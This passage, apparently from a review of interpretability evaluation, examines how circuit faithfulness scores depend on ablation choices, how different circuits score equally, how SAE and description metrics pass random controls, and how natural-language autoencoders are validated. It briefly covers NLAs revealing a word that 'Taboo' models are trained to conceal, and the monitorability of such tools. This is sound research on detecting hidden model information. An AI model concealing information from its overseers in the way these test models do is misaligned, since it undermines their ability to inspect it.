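| Word positions | Keep each head only at the positions the circuit specifies | Treat all positions alike | Lower |
| Size of the average | About seven prompts per sentence template | More prompts | Higher |
| Order of calculation | Average the gaps, then take the percentage | Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

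The IOI circuit specifies connections at particular word positions, so the test that fits it best keeps only those connections at those positions and ablates all others. The circuit's median score on this test was well over 100%, which suggests that it leaves out parts of the model that work against the answer. Miller and colleagues think the original researchers might have chosen different connections if they had seen such a score.

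The score also varied between prompts, by up to 50 percentage points across the middle half of them, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A made-up example with two prompts shows how this can happen and why the order of calculation matters.

| Prompt | Full model's gap | Circuit's gap | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 10,100% |

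The circuit is off by 1 point on each prompt, but the second percentage is very large because the full model's gap between the two names is close to zero. The average of the two percentages is over 5,000%, but averaging the gaps before computing a percentage gives exactly 100% because the two errors cancel.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found this pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The most extreme scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's response was close to zero, and the raw difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. They conclude that most of the variation between prompts is harmless. Their argument explains the extreme percentages, but errors can still cancel across prompts, so a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on individual prompts.

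Evaluators can settle some of the choices in the table by looking at how the circuit is defined. If it is defined as a set of connections, the evaluator should ablate connections. The replacement value is harder to settle because it changes the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a program instead of training, so its workings are known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries information about each character's position. This information is the same for every input, so resampling restores it and the connection looks unnecessary. Replacing the connection's value with zeros removes the information, which makes the connection essential.

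An earlier study had given three circuit-finding methods lower scores for missing connections of this kind. The methods used resampling, but the reference circuit was based on zeros. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to test individual connections, as the third already did. When compared with a reference circuit based on resampling, all three methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to decide first what the circuit is supposed to do. For IOI, zeros are suitable if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and averages are suitable if it should only choose between the names.

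### When the worse circuit scores higher

The replacement value affects which circuit a researcher chooses only if it changes how circuits rank. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They started with 14 reference circuits. Four came from published studies of language models, including IOI, and ten came from InterpBench, a set of small models with known mechanisms. They edited each reference circuit by replacing some of its parts, from a single part up to 75% of the circuit, with the same number from elsewhere in the network. Every comparison was between circuits of equal size, so neither could score higher by containing more of the network.

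Each circuit received two scores:

F = −(average KL divergence between the full model's probabilities and the circuit's)

Q = share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model

F is the faithfulness score, measured on 100 prompts with resampling, means or zeros. Q is measured on 100 different prompts, always with resampling. For Q, the circuit should reproduce the full model's answers, including its mistakes, because the circuit is supposed to explain the model. For Greater-Than, where the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1812 to 18", Q is instead the share of completions that give a later year.

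Geng and colleagues call a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower Q has the higher F. The table gives the misranking rate for pairs of edited circuits. The number in brackets is the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the circuit with the higher F in those pairs.

| Task | Reference size | Resampling | Mean | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 963 connections | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
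| Greater-Than | 235 connections | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring (predicting the next argument in Python documentation) | 24 connections | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym (predicting the letters of an acronym) | 8 heads | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, the circuits and their Q scores were the same in all three columns, so only the replacement value can have raised the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%. At 53.4%, the rate with zeros, the faithfulness score was no better than chance at picking the circuit with the higher Q. Ties do not count as misrankings, so Kendall's tau between F and Q was at most 1 − 2 × 0.534, or about −0.07.

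Zero ablation is not always the worst choice. In comparisons between the published IOI circuit and edited versions of it, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs, compared with 3.9% for zero ablation.

Resampling produced 2,879 misrankings across the four language-model tasks, but most were minor. The median loss was 1 point, and 333 involved a loss of at least 5 points. Using zeros instead produced 16,234 misrankings, with a median loss of 14 points.

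Circuits made by random edits are artificial, so Geng and colleagues also compared circuits found by four automated search methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the model's output by more than a threshold. EAP estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, and EAP-IG refines the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps. Edge-SP uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep. They ran each method 30 times per task with different random seeds and compared only circuits found by the same method.

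| Method | Misranked, resampling | Average loss in Q | Misranked, zeros | Average loss in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

These rates for the four language-model tasks are higher than those for edited circuits under resampling, but a researcher who picked the wrong circuit would usually lose very little. A likely reason is that circuits from the same method are often about equally good. EAP-IG's circuits averaged 98.1% on IOI and 99.7% on Greater-Than, which leaves little room for them to differ.

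Changing the faithfulness metric did not help. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of these pairs overall, a metric based on logit gaps misranked 16.4%, and one based on probability gaps misranked 17.6%. Across all three replacement values, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. The metrics' agreement is weak evidence because all three are computed from the same ablated runs.

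### Are the misrankings mistakes?

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". The parts of a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and ablation changes those signals. A circuit might then score well because it works well with the changed signals, rather than because it reproduces what the intact model does.

This explanation is less convincing under resampling, because Q also comes from ablated runs, so resampling distorts the circuit's inputs in both measurements. The remaining differences are that F and Q use different prompts and that F compares whole sets of probabilities while Q compares only the chosen answers. Either could cause a misranking. With 100 prompts, a median loss of 1 point equals one prompt, so some of the small reversals may be sampling error.

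In other cases F may be right and Q wrong. Suppose the full model always gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10%.

| Circuit | Probability of "Mary" | Q | Average KL divergence (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 51% on every prompt | 100% | 0.35 |
| Y | 90% on 95 prompts, 49% on 5 | 95% | 0.02 |

Under Geng and colleagues' definition, F misranks this pair because it ranks Y above X. But Y reproduces the model exactly on 95 prompts, whereas X barely prefers the right name on any of them. Most researchers would probably consider Y the better explanation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores need not rank circuits the same way, and argue that the size of the losses is what matters.

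The large losses came mainly from zero and mean ablation, where F and Q used different ablations. By itself, such a reversal shows only that two ablations disagree, as Miller and colleagues had already found. Q is not a neutral standard for comparing them. The published docstring circuit matched its model's answers only 34% of the time, which could mean that the circuit is poor or that this form of resampling does not suit it, since its discoverers tested it with a different procedure.

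InterpBench provides better evidence because researchers know which circuit each model uses. In one of its models, edited circuits scored higher than the known circuit in 71.7% of comparisons when the evaluators used zeros, although their Q was 61 points lower on average in those cases. With resampling, edited circuits scored higher in only 1.1% of comparisons. Zeros may remove constant signals that the known circuit needs, such as the position information in Miller and colleagues' example. Whatever the cause, a score that usually ranks a damaged circuit above the real one is a poor guide to the mechanism, though the evidence against resampling is much weaker.

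To test context distortion directly, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the search methods' outputs. Each pair had a loss of at least 0.5 points, and F ranked the worse circuit higher on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits and recalculated F. In 96 cases, at least one restoration made F rank the circuit with the higher Q first, on both the prompts used to find the restoration and the held-out prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

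The result shows that a small change in the surroundings can decide which circuit scores higher. The held-out prompts make it unlikely that the reversals were specific to the prompts used in the search. But all 100 pairs started out misranked, so any reversal counted as a repair, and the figure of 96 does not show how often the same procedure would spoil a correct ranking. The search also allowed up to 50 attempts per pair. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of reversing the ranking, about 95% of pairs would reverse at least once. Applying the same restorations to correctly ranked pairs would show whether they favour the better circuit or just change the rankings regardless of which circuit is better.

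Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new metric, because the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself. They also accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. Even a perfect Q would therefore not rule out that a different circuit could do equally well.

### Different circuits with the same scores

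Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such alternatives deliberately. They looked for "sheaves", which are circuits that still work when everything else is set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections:

loss = unfaithfulness + λ₁ × size + λ₂ × incompleteness + λ₃ × overlap

where each λ sets the weight of a penalty. On IOI they found two circuits in GPT-2 small that always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

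| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

Both circuits do well on the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity, since guessing would give 50%. But they share only 96 of their combined 2,351 connections, or 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches without the overlap penalty, the circuits averaged 987 connections, and only 20 connections appeared in all of them.

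Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a task has no single mechanism, and that the alternatives are active during normal operation rather than only as backups. Their theoretical argument is that a transformer adds its components' outputs together, and many subsets of a long list of numbers have nearly the same sum. If the contributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, both {1, 4} and {2, 3} add up to 5.

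The accuracy scores show that each circuit can do the task when the rest of the network outputs nothing, but not that the intact model uses each circuit separately. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy still falls to chance, so B is not a spare copy of A. Either B depends on some of the connections it shares with A, or the rest of the network disrupts it.

Chen, Jin and colleagues found an even smaller circuit that scored 86.7%, which shows how lenient the test can be. Its three connections run from the input through an early layer and one attention head to the output. It leaves out the connections that determine which words the head attends to, so the head presumably attends to all of them equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so if the head lowers a name's score each time the name appears, "Mary" will score higher without any step that identifies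 the repeated name. The circuit would then get the right answer with a different algorithm from the one in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

A stricter standard makes the circuits more alike. When the search method Edge Pruning only required a circuit to favour the right name, two IOI circuits could share as little as 6.4% of their connections. When it required a circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. Much of the disagreement between circuits therefore comes from the looser standard, but even the stricter one did not identify a unique circuit.

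Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer a different interpretation of low overlap in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. (Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers.) They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then part of it again, and has to produce the word that came next the first time. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using sets of words that were rare, common or in between in the training data, and obtained 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits for different sets of words shared only 37% of their connections on average, which might suggest that the model processes rare and common words differently.

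Three tests suggest that it doesn't:

- Makou and colleagues added the connections found for only one set of words to the core that all the circuits shared. Accuracy on the other sets rose by 81–97% as much as accuracy on the original set.
- In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
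- When they replaced the internal activations for words from one set with those for words from another, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, again in models above 70 million parameters.

They also trained small transformers that used two different rules depending on a cue. Their tests detected a difference in these models, so insensitive tests alone do not explain the negative result on Pythia.

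These scores depend on the ablation too. The main results used resampling. Under mean ablation, the core that all the circuits shared stopped working in the three largest models, and under zero ablation, the circuits in those models fell to near-chance accuracy. Treating components as the unit also made circuits look much better. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component in the core, instead of only the selected connections, the core's accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues found the opposite for the IOI circuit, which scored higher when they ablated connections. Extra connections can evidently help or hinder a circuit, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

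The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. ACDC keeps connections that help to match the full model's probabilities, and the overlaps that Makou and colleagues found are similar to those from Edge Pruning under its stricter standard. Chen, Jin and colleagues required only that a circuit produce the right name, and they penalised overlap, so they found much more varied circuits. Both results fit a model with many interchangeable connections, from which each search picks a different sample. But Makou and colleagues did not test circuits from a search that penalised overlap, so their result does not show that A and B express one mechanism.

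Low overlap can also reflect a real difference. Wu and colleagues found that circuits for the same task differed between sentence templates. On a grammar task in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost nothing with circuits from the other. In one case, an intervention meant to encourage plural verbs used a circuit from a different sentence and encouraged singular verbs instead. Makou and colleagues varied the words in the copying task but not its structure, so their finding may not extend to new templates. Testing each circuit on the other's inputs is more informative than counting shared connections.

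### Completeness and two cheaper checks

If several circuits can be sufficient, one response is to ask for a complete circuit that includes all the alternatives. Completeness is hard to test because the original test compares the circuit with the model after removing every possible subset of the circuit's components from both. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and each needs a run of the circuit and a run of the model. For comparison, *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports that ACDC needed 11,918 runs to find an IOI circuit. A circuit of 963 connections, as in Geng and colleagues' experiment, has about 10²⁹⁰ subsets.

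Researchers can test a random sample of subsets instead, but the sample can miss important cases. Suppose a backup outside the circuit takes over only when ten particular heads are all missing. If the evaluator removes each head with a probability of one half, only one subset in 1,024 will reveal the backup, and a sample of 100 will miss it about 91% of the time. Chen, Yang and colleagues say that later studies remove the whole circuit at once because sampling is unreliable. This test needs only one ablation, and Arora and colleagues use it for their complement score. It measures whether the behaviour needs something in the circuit, which is closer to necessity than to completeness. Circuits A and B both pass, although each omits over 90% of the other.

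A necessity check is still useful alongside faithfulness, because a circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour that the model normally produces in another way. Khadka trained an AI agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small and scored them with

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL is the divergence from the full model and KL_cut is the divergence after cutting every connection. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than an empty circuit. On seven behaviours that the agent had not trained on, removing its circuit left the rest of the model with a score between −0.05 and 0.04. In Makou and colleagues' study, removing the circuit reduced accuracy to exactly 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than 0.5% for the others.

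The other easy check compares the circuit with random subgraphs of the same size. If a random subgraph did equally well, the score would reflect how many connections were chosen rather than which ones. Khadka's random subgraphs scored 0.00 on all seven behaviours, and each of Makou and colleagues' circuits beat 100 random ones.

Outperforming a random circuit is easy, though. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, and one of Khadka's circuits contains 480 of them, or 1.5%. A random selection of that size would include all three connections of a given three-step path only about once in 300,000 tries, so most random subgraphs hardly connect the input to the output. Comparing a circuit with partly altered versions of itself is a harder test. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, replacing a single connection in the IOI circuit lowered average agreement with the model only from 99.00% to 98.96%,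 while replacing 20% of the connections lowered it to 66%. The circuit is clearly far better than a random one, but comparing it with random circuits cannot show whether any particular connection belongs in it.

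## High scores for explanations that explain nothing

Comparing a circuit with random circuits is a control test. Researchers apply a metric to something that lacks the property they want to measure, and the score should fall. Circuit scores fell to about zero, but several common scores for features and descriptions fall much less in control tests.

### Random weights

Adebayo and colleagues made such tests well known in interpretability with their 2018 paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones and found that the saliency maps from some methods barely changed. Those maps could not have depended much on what the networks had learned, however convincing they looked.

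Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE. In a "fuzzing" test, it read a description and some passages with marked words, and judged whether the marked words activate the feature.

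In the largest model, features from the trained and random networks scored about equally well, but in the smallest model, features from the random networks scored worse. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar, except for loss recovered, which means little here because a random network predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the description scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the random networks did well because they respond to the same word fairly consistently, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. One feature from an untrained network fired on "papers", and its description correctly mentioned the word. The description is accurate, but its high score is not evidence that the network has learned a concept.

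A different measure did separate the networks. If pₜ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t, then

token entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With base-2 logarithms, a feature that fires on only one word has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and good descriptions. In random networks, entropy stayed low, and the features that fired on many words tended to have worse descriptions. But high entropy alone does not show that a feature is meaningful, because features from the control with constantly changing word vectors also had high entropy, and their descriptions were meaningless.

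Scores on practical tasks can also distinguish a trained network from a random one. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on three networks' representations of 909,873 CT and MRI images. Two of the networks were BiomedParse, a model for medical images, and a copy of it with random weights. The SAEs explained 59–92% of the variance in the random network's representations, compared with 89–94% for the trained one. But when classifiers used the SAE features to identify anatomy, the random network reached an AUC of only 0.606 to 0.651, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best SAE for the trained network reached about 0.82.

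The low AUC is presumably due to the random network rather than the SAE, since an SAE cannot recover information that its input lacks. Reconstruction scores don't reveal the problem because they only measure how well the SAE copies whatever the network produces.

Wesp and colleagues also scored whether the images that most activate a feature show the same few organs. They report that the random network scored well below both trained networks, but its range of 0.038–0.202 overlaps BiomedParse's 0.036–0.394. Only the other trained network, DINOv3, was clearly separate from the random one, at 0.356–0.714. Still, the random network's best score was about half of BiomedParse's, a clearer difference than Heap and colleagues found for their largest language model. This may be because words, unlike individual pixels, already have meanings before a network processes them.

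### Random feature directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

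When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. SAEs with similar reconstruction scores therefore differed greatly in how many true features they found.

The failure depends on the data. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. In an easier test by Heap and colleagues, with 512 features in 256 dimensions, well-tuned SAEs recovered nearly all the features. Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so they may be easier or harder to recover than those in either dataset.

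Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on real activations from Gemma-2-2B. The first had a frozen decoder, so its feature directions stayed at their random starting values. The second had a nearly frozen decoder, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The third had a frozen encoder, so random directions determined which inputs activated each feature, and training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

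| BatchTopK SAE, 160 active features | Variance explained | Sparse probing (one feature) | RAVEL (editing facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| No skill | 0 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

The paper's summary says that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But the 0.69 comes from the version with a frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the version with a nearly frozen one, and neither did well on everything. Across two architectures and three model layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each version had only three training runs, so some of the other comparisons may have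 missed real differences.

RAVEL, in the last row of the table, averages two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only about a quarter of the way from that baseline to the trained SAE's 0.72. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53. The restricted versions came close to them there mainly because the trained SAEs scored barely higher than an edit that does nothing.

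Description scores stayed high with a nearly frozen decoder, at 0.88 compared with 0.90 for full training. The small difference is not very surprising, because description scores test only the encoder, which was free to learn in this version. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant control, and it lowered the scores more. Only about 30% of features with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing would give 0.5.

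A nearly frozen direction also isn't entirely random. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can be written as

direction = 0.8 × (random starting direction) + 0.6 × (learned direction)

The learned part could account for much of the RAVEL score. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by raising the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the learned part to about 0.31. The score fell only to 0.68, so small adjustments to random directions are enough for fairly good editing. A high RAVEL score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the directions the model uses.

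### Scoring a description without reading it

A control can also remove the description and leave the test unchanged. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for simple rules that could pass description tests using only how software had built the questions. The main example comes from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features, descriptions and scores. It builds a fuzzing test as follows:

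1. Take 20 passages that activate the feature. In each, mark every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum.
2. Count all the active tokens in these passages, including weakly active ones. Average the counts and round up to get a number, n.
3. Take five passages that do not activate the feature and mark n tokens in each.
4. Have a language model read the description and judge whether the marked tokens in each passage fit it.

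Steps 1 and 2 use different thresholds. Suppose each activating passage has three active tokens, with activations of 10, 2 and 1. Only the first reaches 30% of the maximum, so each activating passage gets one mark. But all three count towards n, so each non-activating passage gets three marks. Someone could then answer every question correctly by counting marks, without reading the passages.

Chen tested this on 500 features of GPT-2 small, using 1,001 stored tests. Non-activating passages averaged 3.6 marks and activating ones 1.9. The counting rule answers "yes" unless a passage has exactly n marks. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating passages) was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

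The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen supplied n, which comes from the feature's activations. A weaker rule uses only the marks in one test and answers "yes" to any passage with fewer marks than the test's maximum. It scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests of Gemma features, it scored 0.837 and the language models scored 0.794, but the difference was too uncertain to show which was better. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from a version of its code. The code also reproduced the stored order of the passages, which supports the reconstruction.

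These results show that a high score was possible without the description, but the language models may not have used the shortcut. Chen rebuilt the tests so that the number and position of marks no longer revealed the answer. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, about chance. The score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original language models, changed by only 0.001, so it had apparently not been counting marks.

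A token's position can also reveal the answer. In another type of test, a model predicts how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. Neuronpedia's passages are usually 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so a rule can predict that the feature fires on the ninth token. On 49 features, this rule reached a correlation of about 0.72, while Jev, a commercial model that read the descriptions, reached 0.48.

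Chen then cut longer passages from ordinary text at random positions. The centre rule's score fell to 0.003 and Jev's fell from 0.48 to 0.33, but Jev scored only 0.013 when given descriptions of other features. The 0.33 is therefore better evidence about the descriptions than the 0.48. Most of Jev's drop came from the longer passages, not from removing the position clue.

Chen does not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. A shortcut that raises every score equally would leave the order unchanged. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the original and new passages, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and one published difference between two Gemma SAEs remained without the mark clues. But the evidence that rankings are safe is limited. When Chen added a position clue for about half of the features, the test for damaged rankings missed it in all 200 trials.

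Chen recommends reporting, beside every description's score, the best score that a rule can get without the description. A score would count as evidence for a description only if the real description beats that rule and a shuffled description does not. This control can reveal problems that repeated measurements miss. For example, van der Ben and colleagues measured the variance from changing the scoring procedure, but a clue present in every version would not have added to it.

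### Rebuilding an activation from text

Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, use English text in place of a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector where it would normally receive a word, and writes a short description. The reconstructor reads only that description and produces a vector. Training rewards both for bringing the new vector, ĥ, close to the original, h. The usual score is

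fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that developers validate NLAs with the same quantity that they train them to improve.

Reconstruction doesn't require readable text, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Anthropic first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for moving too far from that style. The penalty keeps the text fluent and therefore more convincing, but doesn't make it true.

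In their critique, Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. Suppose a description makes two claims: that the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be all the reconstructor needs, and the second, which is about what the activation does, might not affect the reconstruction. If it does, a false claim that produces the same vector will score just as well as a true one. A description can therefore be sufficient for reconstruction without being faithful to what the activation does.

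Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested individual claims by deleting them and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Reconstruction therefore favours truth to some extent, although both trends were noisy. But the deleted claims were all about the input text, which a reader can check anyway, rather than the model's reasoning. The rate of invented details also did not fall during training.

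Interventions provide better evidence than reconstruction scores because only interventions can show that a direction in the model's activations affects its output. In one experiment, a description said that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed a vector from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but think it leaves open whether a state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards a certain output.

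In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested NLAs on "Taboo" models, each of which conceals a particular word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. NLAs can evidently recover true information that a model is hiding, so it would be wrong to dismiss their text as invention. But naming a hidden word is a form of identification, which Šekrst and Geld would expect NLAs to do well.

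They argue convincingly about what the score can establish, but they do not show how often claims about a model's reasoning are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses to check by other methods. Šekrst and Geld would add a separate field for claims about what a state does, and mark those claims as unverified until they pass an intervention test. One such test, based on the "mouse" experiment, is to edit a claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does not, the score provides no support for the claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

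### Explanations from memory

Another way to score an explanation is to compare it with one published by human experts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that designs and runs its own experiments on a circuit's components. They tested it on six published circuit analyses, including the IOI circuit, and had GPT-5 match its explanations to the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers.

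But Claude could give at least one of the answers from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked about the IOI circuit, Claude listed specific heads and their roles, including the Name Movers, without any experiments. This was easy to miss because the agent never mentioned recognising the task and usually didn't use the paper's terminology. For another circuit, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results once, did about as well as the agent. This could mean that those results were sufficient or that both systems relied partly on memory and guesswork.

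To find out how much the experiments mattered, the researchers corrupted the IOI results before Claude saw them:

corrupted result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. If Claude were only reciting the published circuit, its accuracy would have stayed the same at any α, so memory cannot explain all of its performance. At lower values accuracy changed little, either because Claude could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it filled the gaps from memory.

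The published answers may also be wrong. One paper describes a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 examples. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

They therefore propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The size of the change serves as a distance between the heads, and each head gets a silhouette score:

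silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Here a is the head's average distance to others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2, the experts' groups averaged 0.21, the agent's 0.03 and random groups −0.28, so this metric passes a random control. Its agreement with the published groupings, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 but only 0.03 in Pythia-160M. It also scores only the grouping, so an agent could sort every head correctly, describe every group wrongly and still get a high score.

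## Studies with human participants

Researchers can compute most of the scores described so far without anyone using the explanation. Experiments with people test whether explanations that score well are also useful. They measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people like an explanation, whether it makes them trust the model more, and whether it helps them predict the model's behaviour or catch its mistakes.

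The task given to participants determines what a study measures. Pinto and Paquette point out that asking people to choose the best of several explanations gives only a rough measure of plausibility and does not test faithfulness or understanding. People can choose an explanation without having learned anything true about the model from it.

### Heatmaps and image classifiers

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay users images with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether each label was right. Some users also saw a heatmap from one of two attribution methods, GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation. Control heatmaps came from a separate network that finds the most eye-catching object in any picture without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training images with the same label. At least 30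 people tested each method, and each person judged 30 images.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet (varied objects) | Accuracy, Stanford Dogs (breeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

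On ImageNet, users' performance did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heatmap, so heatmaps based on the classifier gave no clear advantage over one made without it. On the dog images, users who saw similar images or Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than those who saw no explanation.

The classifier was wrong on two thirds of these images, half of which the researchers had altered to fool it. When they reweighted the unaltered ImageNet images to match the dataset's usual mix, users who saw heatmaps scored up to 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for users who saw only the classifier's confidence. But the unrelated heatmap also produced a gain, so the improvement is not evidence that people learned how the classifier worked.

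Nguyen and colleagues also compared users' accuracy with three automatic scores for heatmaps. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero. All three scores measure overlap with a box that a person drew around the object, so they come closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. Some images had only two judges per method, which made the accuracy figures noisy and would lower any correlation.

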